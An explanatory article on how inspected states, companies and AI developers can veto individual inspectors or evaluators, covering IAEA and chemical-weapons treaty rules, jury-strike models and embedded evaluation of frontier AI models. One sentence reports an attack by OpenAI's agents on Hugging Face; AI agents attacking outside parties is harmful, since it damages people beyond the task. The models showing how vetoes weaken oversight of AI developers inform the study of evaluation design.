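# Veto power of overseen parties over individual inspectors and auditors

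## What a veto over an individual overseer is

Governments, companies and public agencies that accept outside inspection often have a say in which individuals carry it out. The best-known example comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Before an IAEA inspector can work in a country, the agency sends the inspector's name to that country's government, which may reject that person. The IAEA then proposes somebody else, and the inspection can still go ahead. Iran rejected experienced inspectors in 2023, and the agency's director general, Rafael Mariano Grossi, condemned the decision even though states may reject inspectors (Davenport, 2023, *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*).

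Similar powers exist outside nuclear affairs. Some companies can object to a named auditor, and some agencies can deny an investigator the security clearance the job requires. Developers of the most capable ("frontier") AI models have begun to admit outside testers on terms that give the developer influence over who is chosen. In each case, the party under inspection can change who inspects it without openly contesting the inspection.

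### Terms

The *overseen party* is the state, company or agency under inspection, audit or evaluation. An *overseer* is an outside inspector, auditor, examiner or evaluator. In AI, an *evaluator* is an outside person or organisation that tests a developer's models or safety practices, and an *embedded evaluator* does this work inside the developer for weeks or months with some internal access. The *pool* is the set of qualified people from whom overseers come.

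*Strictness* means how likely an overseer is to find and report a real violation, regardless of their manner. An inspector who raises ten false alarms and misses the one real breach is not strict in this sense.

*Designation* is the formal naming of an individual as an inspector for a particular state. A footnote in the IAEA's *The Agency's Inspectors* (1960), an early memorandum on how inspections should work, defines it as assignment to a particular task, as opposed to recruitment or appointment. An inspector whose designation is rejected by a state therefore keeps the job and can still work in other countries. *Withdrawal of designation* here means the removal, at the state's request, of an inspector the agency has already designated.

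An *objection* is a statement by the overseen party that it does not accept a named overseer. A *veto* is an objection that takes effect without anyone else's agreement. If a regulator can overrule a company's objection to an auditor, the company has a right of objection but no veto. Some arrangements combine the two. A state's single refusal of an IAEA inspector works as a veto, but repeated refusals that impede inspections can be referred to the agency's Board of Governors.

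A *need-to-know decision* is a ruling on whether a person, even one with the right clearance, needs a given piece of information for their task.

### The forms such power takes

The overseen party can influence who inspects it in at least seven ways.

- Consent before designation: the inspectorate cannot assign the person until the overseen party says yes.
- Objection within a time limit: the overseen party receives a name and has a fixed period in which to protest, after which the appointment stands.
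- Later withdrawal: the overseen party accepts an overseer, watches that person work, and then asks for the person's removal.
- Nomination: the overseen party names its own overseer, or one member of the team.
- Refusal of a clearance: the overseen party, or a government office close to it, declines to grant the security clearance without which the overseer cannot enter or read anything.
- A need-to-know refusal: the overseer is inside and holds a clearance, but the overseen party rules that the task does not require a certain file, system or conversation.
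- Choice of organisation: the overseen party decides which firm or institute to admit, and so excludes everyone who works somewhere else.

Under a consent rule, an overseen party can stall an appointment by not answering, whereas under an objection rule with a deadline, the appointment goes ahead if the party doesn't answer. The 1960 memorandum required the state's consent and gave it 30 days to say whether it accepted the proposed inspector. The state could still object at any time afterwards.

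Nomination looks like the most extreme form, though in some settings people see it as ordinary fairness. The standard 1972 text for safeguards agreements under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), sends certain disputes to three arbitrators. The state picks one, the IAEA picks one, and those two elect the chair, so neither side controls the result. The idea has had less success in inspection itself. The 1960 memorandum records a proposal to let a country have, on request, inspectors of its own choosing in the team that inspected it, but the Board put off a decision on that and every other proposal about where inspectors should come from.

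The seven forms also differ in how much evidence they leave. A formal objection names somebody, so an inspectorate can count objections and check whether they fall on a certain kind of person. A company that never invites a particular institute leaves no such record. Need-to-know refusals leave some evidence, since the overseer knows the company withheld something but may not know what.

Refusing a person is different in principle from refusing access. A state that bars all inspectors from a plant is in open dispute with the inspectorate, and other states can see it, whereas a state that turns down one inspector and accepts the next has kept its obligations, at least on paper. The distinction blurs when refusals are repeated, since a government that rejects every name has in effect refused inspection. The 1972 text sets the limit at repeated refusals that "would impede the inspections", which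 leaves states considerable room to refuse individuals. The distinction also blurs when a company welcomes an evaluator into the building but keeps them away from the relevant staff, because accepting the person then gives them little useful access.

Vetoes also differ in whether the objecting party must give reasons. The 1960 memorandum required a state to inform the director general of its objection but not to explain it. Reasons are useful because others can check them and because giving a false one carries some risk. But there is also a fair case for not requiring them. A government may suspect an inspector of spying because of a source it cannot reveal, and a written accusation could ruin an innocent inspector's career. The drawback is that, without reasons, outsiders cannot tell an objection to a spy from an objection to a very good inspector.

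### Why an overseen party might refuse someone

Fear of espionage is the oldest reason to veto an inspector. Nuclear inspectors learn how facilities work and where material is kept, and could do serious harm by passing this to a foreign intelligence service. Under the 1972 text, the IAEA must protect industrial secrets and give specific information only to the Board and to staff whose duties require it. A state may accept this promise from the institution and still distrust an individual inspector.

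For companies, the nearest equivalent is an evaluator's link to a rival. In *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Reuters cites people familiar with the talks who say AI developers fear that embedded evaluators could carry proprietary information to competitors. One measure under discussion would stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The fear seems reasonable, because a few dozen people moving between the few leading developers would learn a great deal about all of them.

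The other usual grounds for a veto are conflict of interest, misconduct and safety. An overseer might own shares in the overseen party or be suing it. An inspector might have broken site rules or leaked a confidential draft on an earlier visit. An inspector who is good at accounting but has no radiation training should not walk through a reactor hall. A party might also object, on grounds of fairness, to an overseer who has reached a verdict in advance. Some AI evaluators already face this complaint. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that they have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. The two sides would dispute whether such ties amount to bias or are a reason for working hard at the job.

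These grounds are real, but the overseen party has every reason to object to an overseer whose conflict of interest works against it and little reason to object to one whose conflict works in its favour. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture also had a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its tools to corporate customers, as NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among an evaluator's requirements and rules out equity in the company under evaluation. An outside body might well have asked harder questions about the commercial tie.

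A broad conflict rule can also apply to almost everyone. Robin Bloomfield, who has a background in nuclear safety and is a founder of the British assurance consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies they assess. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. If nearly every competent candidate has some tie, an overseen party can nearly always find a respectable reason to refuse the one it dislikes, so requiring it to state a cause adds little protection.

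The worry about all of these powers is that they remove the strictest people. Grossi's complaint about Iran was about which inspectors it had rejected. The IAEA's Board raised the same point in June 2024, when it called on Iran to reverse its withdrawal of the designations of "several experienced Agency inspectors" (quoted in IAEA, 2024). The security ground for rejecting an inspector and this worry can apply to the same person, because someone who has studied a country's nuclear programme for years knows more that a spy would want to know and is also more likely to notice that something is missing.

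### Why the question has reached AI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive committed his company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing "employee-like access" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and pointed to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside staff inside banks. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Neither pledge included common rules on who picks the evaluators. In an open letter of 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than a hundred signatories asked for independence, several organisations in each company, and protection from retaliation, but none of the letter's five conditions settles who chooses the individuals. Two months later OpenAI said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations,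 according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). By then the company had admitted four organisations and in many cases had the right to approve each member of their teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Having that right does not prove that OpenAI used it to screen evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, criticised the limits on access but called all four organisations good picks.

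### When a veto weakens oversight

A veto over individual overseers makes oversight less strict if overseers differ in strictness, the overseen party can tell who is strict, and the replacements are weaker or arrive late.

A hypothetical example shows why all three matter. Suppose a pool holds ten inspectors. Five would find and report a certain violation 80% of the time, and the other five would do so 40% of the time. An inspectorate that picks at random catches the violation 60% of the time. A state that recognises the five strict inspectors and refuses them all lowers the rate to 40%. If all ten were equally strict, the refusals would change nothing. If the state couldn't tell them apart, it would refuse people at random, and the expected rate would stay at 60%. If the inspectorate replaced every refused strict inspector with another strict one, the refusals would only delay the inspection.

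Overseers differ more when their work leaves more to judgement. The 1972 nuclear text favours instruments, random sampling and material accounting, and a scale gives much the same reading whoever uses it. AI evaluation relies less on such methods. In the assessment that OpenAI has outlined for METR, the evaluators set their own priorities within one training run and decide what to search for, so two capable teams could search in different places and find different things. Researchers who investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face in July 2026 had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said that the output was often wrong or overconfident, as Mother Jones reported. The person reading such output has to decide how hard to challenge it.

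The second condition depends partly on timing. The 1960 memorandum gave a state the proposed inspector's name, nationality, grade and a certificate of qualifications. A government could guess at the inspector's experience from these, but hardly at their persistence. After a few visits it knows much more, which makes later withdrawal of acceptance more precise than refusal at the outset. AI developers may not have to wait, because the field is small and evaluators publish their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which announced one of the four OpenAI placements, described several earlier joint projects with the company, so OpenAI had good information about how Apollo works before the placement began.

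How easily a vetoed overseer can be replaced depends on how many other people are qualified and how much time is available. NPR counted only a few dozen AI evaluation organisations worldwide, so the second choice for a specialised task may be much weaker than the first. Time is probably the tighter constraint. A 30-day wait for an answer on each name, as in the 1960 memorandum, is a nuisance in an inspection regime that runs for decades. It would use up about a quarter of Apollo's four months at OpenAI and most of the six weeks in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, another of the four placements. Tests before a model's release are too short for any such wait. SecureBio, a nonprofit that checks what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model, so an objection to one of its evaluators on the first morning would have ended that person's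 part in the work, however strong the substitute. A voluntary standard for evaluators suggests that at least 20 business days are often necessary.

A veto can weaken oversight without being used. An overseer who expects to lose the next invitation over a strict report may write a milder one. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR said that its work with unreleased models and its access to products without paying for all the computing power it uses "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". The disclosure does not show that METR has softened any finding, but such an incentive makes a low count of refusals weak evidence that a veto is harmless.

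## Models of how a veto changes who inspects

A small example illustrates how much a few refusals can reduce the chance of detection. An inspectorate has ten inspectors. The least strict would find and report a given violation with probability 0.1, the next with probability 0.2, and so on up to the strictest, who would always find and report it. If the inspectorate picks an inspector at random, the chance of detection is the average of the ten probabilities, 5.5 / 10 = 0.55.

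Suppose the overseen party may strike three names before the draw. It strikes the three strictest inspectors, whose detection probabilities (0.8, 0.9 and 1.0) add up to 2.7. The probabilities of the remaining seven add up to 2.8, so the chance of detection falls to 2.8 / 7 = 0.40.

Sending a bigger team does not solve this problem. If three inspectors work independently, the chance that all of them miss the violation is the product of their individual chances of missing it. For example, a team with detection probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 fails 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6% of the time. The average failure rate is 7.9% across the 120 possible teams from the full pool and 20.4% across the 35 possible teams after the strikes. The strikes therefore multiply a team's failure rate by 2.6, compared with about 1.3 for a lone inspector (from 45% to 60%). The increase is larger for teams because 36 of the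 original 120 included the inspector who never misses, and those teams could not fail.

It is generous to assume that inspectors on a team catch violations independently, since they share documents and follow the same plan. At the other extreme, a stricter inspector catches everything a more lenient colleague would, so the team catches only what its strictest member catches. The failure rate then rises from 17.5% to 40%.

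The example also assumes that the overseen party knows each inspector's strictness exactly, that the inspectorate neither recruits replacements nor influences who is drawn, that inspectors work the same way whether or not anyone can refuse them, and that refusing has no downside for the overseen party. Real inspectors differ in strictness, but a range of 0.1 to 1.0 may well be wider than in most real pools.

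### Equal strikes and unlimited strikes

If the inspectorate can also strike three names, it removes the three weakest inspectors. Four remain, with probabilities from 0.4 to 0.7, and the average for a single draw returns to 0.55. A team of three fails 8.6% of the time, slightly more often than with no strikes, because the best inspectors are still gone.

Equal strikes protect the average only if the pool is roughly symmetrical. When strict inspectors are rare, equal strikes can remove all of them. For example, a pool with eight inspectors at 0.2 and two at 0.9 averages 0.34. If each side strikes two, the overseen party removes both strict inspectors, the inspectorate removes two of the eight weak ones, and the average drops to 0.20.

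Unlimited strikes are much worse. Suppose the inspectorate proposes one name at a time from a large pool in which strictness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the overseen party refuses anyone above 0.4. It accepts 40% of the names, so it needs 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 proposals on average. The inspector it accepts has an average strictness of 0.2, compared with 0.5 without a veto, so an average of 1.5 refusals reduces average strictness by 60%. A party that refused everyone above 0.1 would reduce the average to 0.05, but it would need ten proposals on average, and nine refusals in a row are hard to pass off as routine.

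### When the overseen party knows strictness only roughly

An overseen party can weaken inspection without knowing exactly how the inspectors rank. In the pool of ten, suppose it can tell the stricter five from the other five but can't rank them within each group. It strikes three of the stricter five at random. Their average is 0.8, so the seven who remain average (5.5 − 2.4) / 7 = 0.44. The pool's average falls about 70% as far as it would if the party knew the full ranking and struck the three strictest.

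American jury trials, in which each side may dismiss a set number of potential jurors without giving a reason, provide some evidence on how well people guess. Zeisel and Diamond (1978), in *The Effect of Peremptory Challenges on Jury and Verdict*, asked the dismissed jurors in 12 federal criminal trials to stay in the courtroom, watch the case and say how they would have voted. They then scored each side's strikes from −100 (worst possible) to +100 (best possible). Prosecutors averaged −0.5, no better than chance, and defence lawyers averaged +17.0. If an overseen party were as good at spotting strict inspectors as those defence lawyers were at spotting hostile jurors, it would lower the average in the pool of ten only from 0.55 to about 0.52.

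That comparison probably makes the inspectorate look less vulnerable to vetoes than it is. The lawyers knew little beyond a juror's job, household and answers to a few questions from the judge, whereas a government may have watched an inspector at work for years. Ford (2010), in *Modeling the Effects of Peremptory Challenges on Jury Selection and Jury Verdicts*, expected even the lawyers to improve as software and personal data became cheaper. The effect in a single trial could also be much larger than the average. In one of the 12 trials, Zeisel and Diamond estimated that the strikes cut the chance of a conviction from 84% to 12%. The size of that effect is uncertain because they had to estimate some of the votes and did not choose the trials at random.

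### Inspectors who soften their reports

An inspector who wants to be accepted again has a reason to hold back. If future work in a country is worth 10 to an inspector, in arbitrary units, and a severe report raises the chance of a refusal from 5% to 45%, the report reduces the expected value of that work by 0.4 × 10 = 4. The inspector will write it only if duty, pride and professional credit are together worth more than 4. They usually would be for a blatant breach but might not be for an ambiguous finding, so the inspector would hold back mostly in judgement calls, such as how long to pursue an odd reading or whether to call a gap in the records "unexplained" or "minor".

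A veto can greatly reduce detection even if it is never used. In the earlier example of a big pool, where the overseen party refuses anyone above 0.4, suppose that every stricter inspector knows this and eases off to exactly 0.4. The 40% who were already below 0.4 average 0.2, and the other 60% are now at 0.4, so the overall average is 0.32. That is higher than the 0.2 that results when strict inspectors don't ease off and the party refuses them, but far below the original 0.5.

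The problem could be worse if the party always strikes the three strictest inspectors, however strict they are. No level of strictness is then safe from a veto, because each inspector gains by being slightly milder than the next.

The strength of this pressure depends on how much the overseer loses from a refusal. It should be modest for an IAEA inspector, who can still work in other countries. A small organisation that relies on invitations from a few companies has more to lose. *Does Information about Arbitrators' Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy* (2013) examines how a private arbitrator's incentive to rule impartially changes when the parties who choose the arbitrator can see past decisions. Unlike an inspector who fears a veto and has to please only the inspected party, an arbitrator has to stay acceptable to both sides of a dispute.

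### What a refusal gives away

Refusing an inspector can also backfire by raising suspicion. Suppose that 10 of 100 states are hiding a violation. Six of those ten refuse a strict inspector, and so do 18 of the 90 honest states, perhaps because they fear spies. Six of the 24 refusals then come from violators, so a refusal raises the probability of a hidden violation from 10% to 25%. If half of the honest states routinely refused, the figure would be only 12%. Frequent refusals by honest states therefore make a violator's refusal less suspicious. Even in the first case, three quarters of the refusing states are innocent, so an inspectorate that punished every refusal would mostly punish innocent states.

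Suspicion matters if it leads to something the overseen party dislikes, such as extra inspections, a public rebuke or lost business. A little algebra shows how this changes its behaviour. Let *c* be the cost of one refusal, *L* the loss from being caught, and *t* the strictness above which the party refuses. If the party holds a candidate of strictness *t*, one more draw from the evenly spread pool would lower the chance of detection by *t*²/2 on average. The party keeps refusing as long as that gain is worth more than the refusal costs, so its cut-off satisfies

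*t*²/2 = *c*/*L*.

The cut-off is 0.4 when the party loses 8% as much from a refusal as from being caught. If the outside reaction quadruples the loss from a refusal, to 32%, the cut-off rises to 0.8 and the average for accepted inspectors rises from 0.2 to 0.4. At 50%, the party accepts every inspector.

This protection requires somebody to see the refusal and know whom it removed. A pattern of refusals can be strong evidence that a party didn't choose at random, since striking three of ten inspectors at random would remove exactly the three strictest only once in 120 times. But the pattern can't establish the motive, because a real fear of espionage could produce the same one.

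### Strikes by two sides: juries

The closest formal work is on juries. In *Optimal Jury Selection* (1978), Brams and Davis treated strikes as a game between defence and prosecution. Potential jurors come up one at a time in random order. Both sides know each juror's probability of voting to convict, how that probability varies across the population, and how many strikes each side has left. The defence tries to minimise the chance of conviction, and the prosecution tries to maximise it. Brams and Davis solved the game by working backwards from the last choice.

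In the model in *Exclusion of Extreme Jurors and Minority Representation* (Moro and Van der Linden, 2020), the defence at each point strikes any juror whose probability of convicting is above one cut-off, and the prosecution strikes any juror below a lower one, so the two never want to strike the same person. In the paper's simplest example, the court needs one juror and each side has one strike. A tenth of the population has a probability of convicting between 0 and 0.5, and the rest have one between 0.5 and 1. The prosecution strikes the first juror if that probability is below 0.62, the defence does so if it is above 0.78, and anyone in between serves. If the prosecution has used its strike, the defence strikes the next juror if the probability is above 0.70, which is the average for a random replacement.

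The same backward reasoning applies to an inspection if the prosecution is removed from the model. In the evenly spread pool, an overseen party with no vetoes left gets an inspector at 0.5 on average. A party with one veto should therefore refuse anyone above 0.5. Half the time it accepts the first inspector proposed, at 0.25 on average, and half the time it gets a replacement at 0.5 on average, for an overall average of 0.375. With two vetoes, it should refuse anyone above 0.375 at the first proposal, and so on. The table compares this with a rule under which the party sees all the names at once and strikes all but one.

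| Vetoes | Average strictness, names one at a time | Average strictness, full list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The first veto removes a quarter of the inspection's power, more than the second or third does. Capping the number of vetoes therefore helps less than one might expect, unless the cap is zero.

The full list is also the more dangerous design when only the overseen party has strikes, because it helps that party remove more of the strict inspectors. It is well regarded in the jury literature, where both sides have strikes and both can use them more accurately. Brams and Davis (1976), in *To Challenge or Not to Challenge*, favoured it because nobody can then gain from the timing of strikes. Moro and Van der Linden proved that it is better than a random draw at keeping out jurors who are extreme enough, whereas striking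 one at a time can do worse than a random draw if the population is very lopsided. In their simulations of 12-person juries with six strikes a side, only about 1% of juries chosen from a full list included anyone from the tenth of the population least likely to convict. The figure was 30% to 56% when jurors came up one at a time, and about 73% with no strikes.

Equal strikes mostly cancel out in Ford's model too. He started from a population in which the average juror had a 55.6% chance of voting to convict. When each side struck 24 people from a list of 60, the average rose only to 56.0%. The spread between jurors shrank by more than three quarters, because the strikes removed jurors at both ends of the range. In more lopsided populations, the average moved by up to 3.5 percentage points.

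### Choosing an arbitrator

In arbitration, two parties let a private individual decide their dispute, and they usually have a say in choosing that person. *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight, 2014) studies a common method called veto-rank. With five candidates, each side strikes two and ranks the other three without seeing the opponent's choices, and the remaining candidate with the best combined rank is chosen. If both sides answer honestly, no other candidate would suit both better, and neither side gets someone below its middle choice.

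However, a party can often do better by misstating its preferences. If it expects its opponent to strike an unqualified candidate, it can save its own strike for somebody else. De Clippel and colleagues proved that no method in which both sides choose simultaneously can guarantee the two good properties once the parties act strategically. They proposed shortlisting instead, in which one side picks three of the five candidates and the other appoints one of those three. Shortlisting is the simplest method that guarantees both properties whichever side goes first. The proofs assume that each side knows the other's full ranking. The problems with veto-rank arise when the two rankings are not exact opposites.

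They then tested both methods on 158 students, who chose among five options worth between nothing and a dollar. Depending on the preferences they were given, only 26% to 50% of the students played veto-rank honestly. Between 9% and 27% of veto-rank outcomes lacked at least one of the good properties, compared with 3% to 18% under shortlisting.

A shortlist can give an overseen party a real choice of inspector, and a way to avoid somebody it distrusts, without weakening oversight, provided that the inspectorate writes the list, knows who is strict and wants strict people. Suppose the inspectorate lists the five strictest of its ten inspectors and lets the party choose. The party picks the mildest of the five, whose strictness is 0.6, compared with an average of 0.55 for a random draw. If the inspectorate lists only the three strictest, the result is 0.8. If the party writes the list of three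 instead, it offers the three mildest inspectors, and the best the inspectorate can do is 0.3.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Juries and arbitration have two opposed parties with comparable rights, and most of the good results depend on that. Ford counted forty American states that always give prosecution and defence the same number of strikes, and none that give the defendant fewer. Some rules favour the accused. In the federal felony trials that Zeisel and Diamond studied, the defence had ten strikes and the prosecution six. The fairness argument for this, which Ford traces to the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, is that a defendant should have confidence in the people who decide the case. An overseen party can reasonably ask for something similar. But the prosecution still has strikes, while the people an inspection is meant to protect, such as neighbouring states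 or the public, usually can't reject an inspector for being too mild. The inspectorate may act for them when it chooses which names to put forward, if it has enough staff and is willing to do so.

"Extreme" also means something different for inspectors than for jurors. A juror at either end of the range may be biased, so a court has reason to exclude jurors at both ends. An inspector who always finds real violations isn't biased against anyone, and removing that person makes the inspection worse.

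Unlike either side in the jury game, the overseen party often knows whether there is a violation and where. It can therefore refuse the one specialist who would find it and accept nine others who are stricter in general. This might raise the average strictness of the pool while reducing the chance of finding that violation to zero.

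## Treaty rules on refusing an inspector

Negotiators of an inspection treaty have to decide how long a state may take to respond to a proposed inspector, and what happens if it keeps refusing. The IAEA's rules on accepting inspectors changed over four decades. Its founding treaty gave states only a right to be consulted, the model agreement of the 1970s required their consent, and a 1997 protocol treats silence as acceptance. The treaties on chemical weapons and landmines also restrict objections once an inspection is close.

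### From consultation to consent

Article XII of the IAEA's Statute, which opened for signature in October 1956, lets the agency send inspectors whom it has designated "after consultation with the State or States concerned". Under this wording, a government can argue against a particular inspector, but the agency makes the final decision. Inspectors have access at all times to all the places, data and people they need to check that nobody is diverting material. The state may send its own officials along, provided that they don't delay or impede the inspectors.

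Article XII of the Statute applies only as far as it is relevant to a given project or arrangement, so a state and the agency still had to agree on how inspections would work. The first detailed rules were in the annex to the 1960 memorandum, which required the state's consent. The Board of Governors put the annex into effect in June 1961, and the IAEA's *The Agency's Inspectorate* (1961) reproduces it. This text, usually called the Inspectors Document, was a guide for negotiators and bound a state only once the state had accepted its provisions in an agreement.

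In June 1961 the Board also settled where inspectors should come from, a question it had put off a year earlier. The director general would appoint them as agency staff after the Board had approved their applications, so a country had no right to put inspectors of its own choosing on a team. But a government with a seat on the Board could try to persuade the other members to reject an applicant altogether. If that failed, it could still refuse that person as an inspector on its own territory, without anyone's support and without giving a reason.

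Under the Inspectors Document, responding to abuse is up to one official, the director general, who "may" refer repeated refusals to the Board if he or she thinks they would impede inspections. This discretion allows a disagreement to be settled quietly, but a director general who wants to avoid a quarrel can also tolerate a long run of refusals.

### The model agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

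Most states' safeguards agreements follow the IAEA's 1972 model, whose document number is INFCIRC/153. Its paragraph 9 goes further than the Statute, since the agency "shall secure the consent of the State" to each designation. A set of teaching slides by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) puts the procedure under the heading "Inspectors are approved by the inspected". Paragraphs 9 and 85 together work like this:

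1. The director general writes to the state with the official's name, qualifications, nationality, grade and any other relevant particulars.
2. The state has 30 days from receiving the letter to reply whether it accepts.
3. If it accepts, the director general may designate the official and informs the state.
4. If it objects, either at this stage or at any time after the designation, the agency must propose one or more alternatives.
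5. If repeated refusals would impede the inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the Board "with a view to appropriate action".

The second step has a deadline but no consequence for missing it, so a government can stall by leaving the letter unanswered. It could also argue that an unanswered letter isn't a refusal, which would make it harder to show the Board a pattern of refusals.

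The model partly deals with this problem for the first inspections under a new agreement. The agency needs inspectors quickly to check the design of facilities and the state's initial report of its nuclear material, so the two sides should finish those designations within 30 days of the agreement's entry into force. If that looks impossible, the agency uses inspectors with temporary designations. The wording doesn't make clear whether a state could refuse a temporary inspector too. The exception doesn't cover the routine inspections that follow.

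A state can also object shortly before an inspection. The agency must send the inspectors' names before an announced routine inspection, at least 24 hours ahead for the most sensitive plants and stores, which hold plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and at least a week ahead elsewhere. Nothing in paragraph 9 stops a government from objecting to a name when it receives that notice. The agency would then have to find a substitute whom the state has already accepted, or do without the rejected inspector's skills. Inspections without notice avoid this problem, presumably because the state sees no names in advance, but the agency may use them for only a portion of its routine visits.

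The model doesn't define "appropriate action", but elsewhere it gives the Board strong powers. If the Board decides that a step by the state is essential and urgent for verification, it can call on the state to take that step without delay, even during a dispute procedure. If it finds that the agency can't verify that no diversion has taken place, it may report the state to all members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly, and it may cut off assistance. A state can take most disputes about its agreement to arbitration, but not a dispute over such a finding. The Board seems unlikely to use these powers over one or two rejected inspectors. They suit a case in which refusals have left the agency unable to do its work, and by then much time has probably passed.

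### How the Additional Protocol treats silence

In the early 1990s it emerged that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme despite having a full safeguards agreement. That discovery, and later events in North Korea, led governments to give inspectors more legal authority. The Board approved a standard text, the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997, according to the IAEA. It is mainly meant to help inspectors find nuclear activities that a state has not declared. Article 11, a small part of the protocol, covers the designation of inspectors.

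The American government explained the article to legislators in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a commentary on the protocol that the United States signed. The director general notifies the state that the Board has approved an official as an inspector. The state then has three months from receipt to reject that person, or the official counts as designated. The United States also kept the right to withdraw its acceptance later. Under the model text, a notification counts as received seven days after the agency sends it by registered mail, so a state can't extend the deadline by claiming that the letter never arrived.

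Article 11 reduces paperwork because a state has to write only when it objects to an inspector. Suppose the agency has 200 inspectors and wants all of them available in 100 states. Under the 1972 model, it needs 20,000 separate acceptances. If the agency replaces a tenth of its inspectors each year, it needs another 2,000 acceptances every year, and each requires a reply from a state. Under Article 11, if states object to 2% of those new designations, they send 40 letters a year, and the other 1,960 designations go through without a reply.

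Article 11 also ties notification to the Board's approval of an official, whereas under the older procedure the director general wrote to a state when proposing an official for that state. The agency can therefore notify every state with a protocol as soon as it has a new inspector, and the three months will usually have passed by the time it wants to send that person somewhere.

All this helps with slow or disorganised governments, but not with a determined one, which can still reject anyone within the three months or remove an inspector afterwards. Such a government also has more time than before. If the agency proposed three candidates in succession and the state rejected each on the last permitted day, the process would take about nine months, compared with three under a 30-day limit. The agency can avoid most of that delay by proposing many candidates at once.

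Article 12 addresses visa delays, which could otherwise keep out accepted inspectors and undo much of what Article 11 achieves. The 1972 model required states to issue visas "as quickly as possible". The protocol requires states to issue them within one month of a request, and the visas must allow several entries and last at least a year.

The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* requires any protocol with a state that has a comprehensive safeguards agreement to contain all of the model's measures, including the default in Article 11. But a state doesn't have to sign a protocol, and without one it stays under the consent rule. On matters the protocol doesn't cover, the older agreement still applies as far as the two are compatible. A state that rejects an inspector under Article 11 should therefore still be offered another inspector, and the director general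 should be able to refer repeated refusals to the Board.

The American commentary also shows that control over individual inspectors can continue after they arrive. The United States and the agency agreed on a list of measures for protecting sensitive places during a visit, such as covering equipment and logging off computers. In exceptional cases, only individual inspectors may enter certain parts of a location, and the commentary does not specify who chooses them. The agency could benefit if it picks the best-qualified member of its team, but if the host chooses, the measure works much like a veto over the rest of the team for the rooms that may matter most.

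### What the negotiators argued about

Designation seems not to have been one of the main disputes. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, examined the records of the committee that drafted the protocol in 1996 and 1997. Their volume on the major issues has chapters on environmental sampling, advance notice, restrictions during visits and the protection of information, among others, but none on designating inspectors. Some delegations may still have disliked Article 11, but it might have caused little trouble because states kept their power to refuse inspectors and the United States had already followed similar procedures voluntarily for several years. The committee also began with a relatively complete draft from the agency's secretariat, which, according to *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol*,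 is why the whole negotiation was short.

The committee did argue about individual consent when it discussed the protocol's two annexes, which list the activities states must report and the equipment and materials whose export they must report. The secretariat wanted the Board to update these lists on its own. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, Egypt and Syria were among those who wanted each state to approve any change. Belgium objected that it did not always have a seat on the Board. The secretariat replied that it understood the reluctance, but that going back to every government and parliament over technical changes was cumbersome and that other international agreements increasingly avoided it. Finland suggested that a change take effect after 90 days unless a state entered a reservation, which is essentially the method Article 11 uses for inspectors.

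The committee went further than Finland had suggested. The Board can amend the lists on the advice of a group of experts open to all members, and the change binds every state with a protocol four months later, whether or not that state agrees. States kept an individual veto over inspectors but not over the lists. One likely reason is that a veto over the lists would have left different states with different duties, which Belgium called an "à la carte" protocol. Rejecting an inspector leaves a state's duties unchanged, and the harm is harder to see because it depends on who the replacement is.

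### Chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in April 1997, a few weeks before the IAEA's Board approved the Additional Protocol. Its rules, in Part II of its Verification Annex, are stricter. The Technical Secretariat, the convention's inspectorate, sends every member state a list of proposed inspectors and inspection assistants with their names, nationalities, ranks, qualifications and professional experience. Each state must acknowledge the list immediately and then has 30 days to reject anyone on it in writing. It doesn't have to give a reason. Anyone it doesn't reject in that time counts as designated.

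The 30 days start when the state acknowledges the list, so a state that breaks its duty to acknowledge it could try to argue that the period never started. The Additional Protocol's rule about registered mail leaves less room for that argument, although its three-month limit is much longer.

A state may also object to an inspector it has already accepted, but the objection takes effect only 30 days after the Technical Secretariat receives it. Once the state has received notice of an inspection, it may not seek to remove anyone on the team list for that inspection. Suppose a government objects to a chemist on 1 March and on 10 March receives notice of an inspection on 12 March, with the chemist on the team. The objection doesn't take effect until 31 March, so the chemist can still take part. Under the IAEA's 1972 model, the government could have waited for the notice and objected then.

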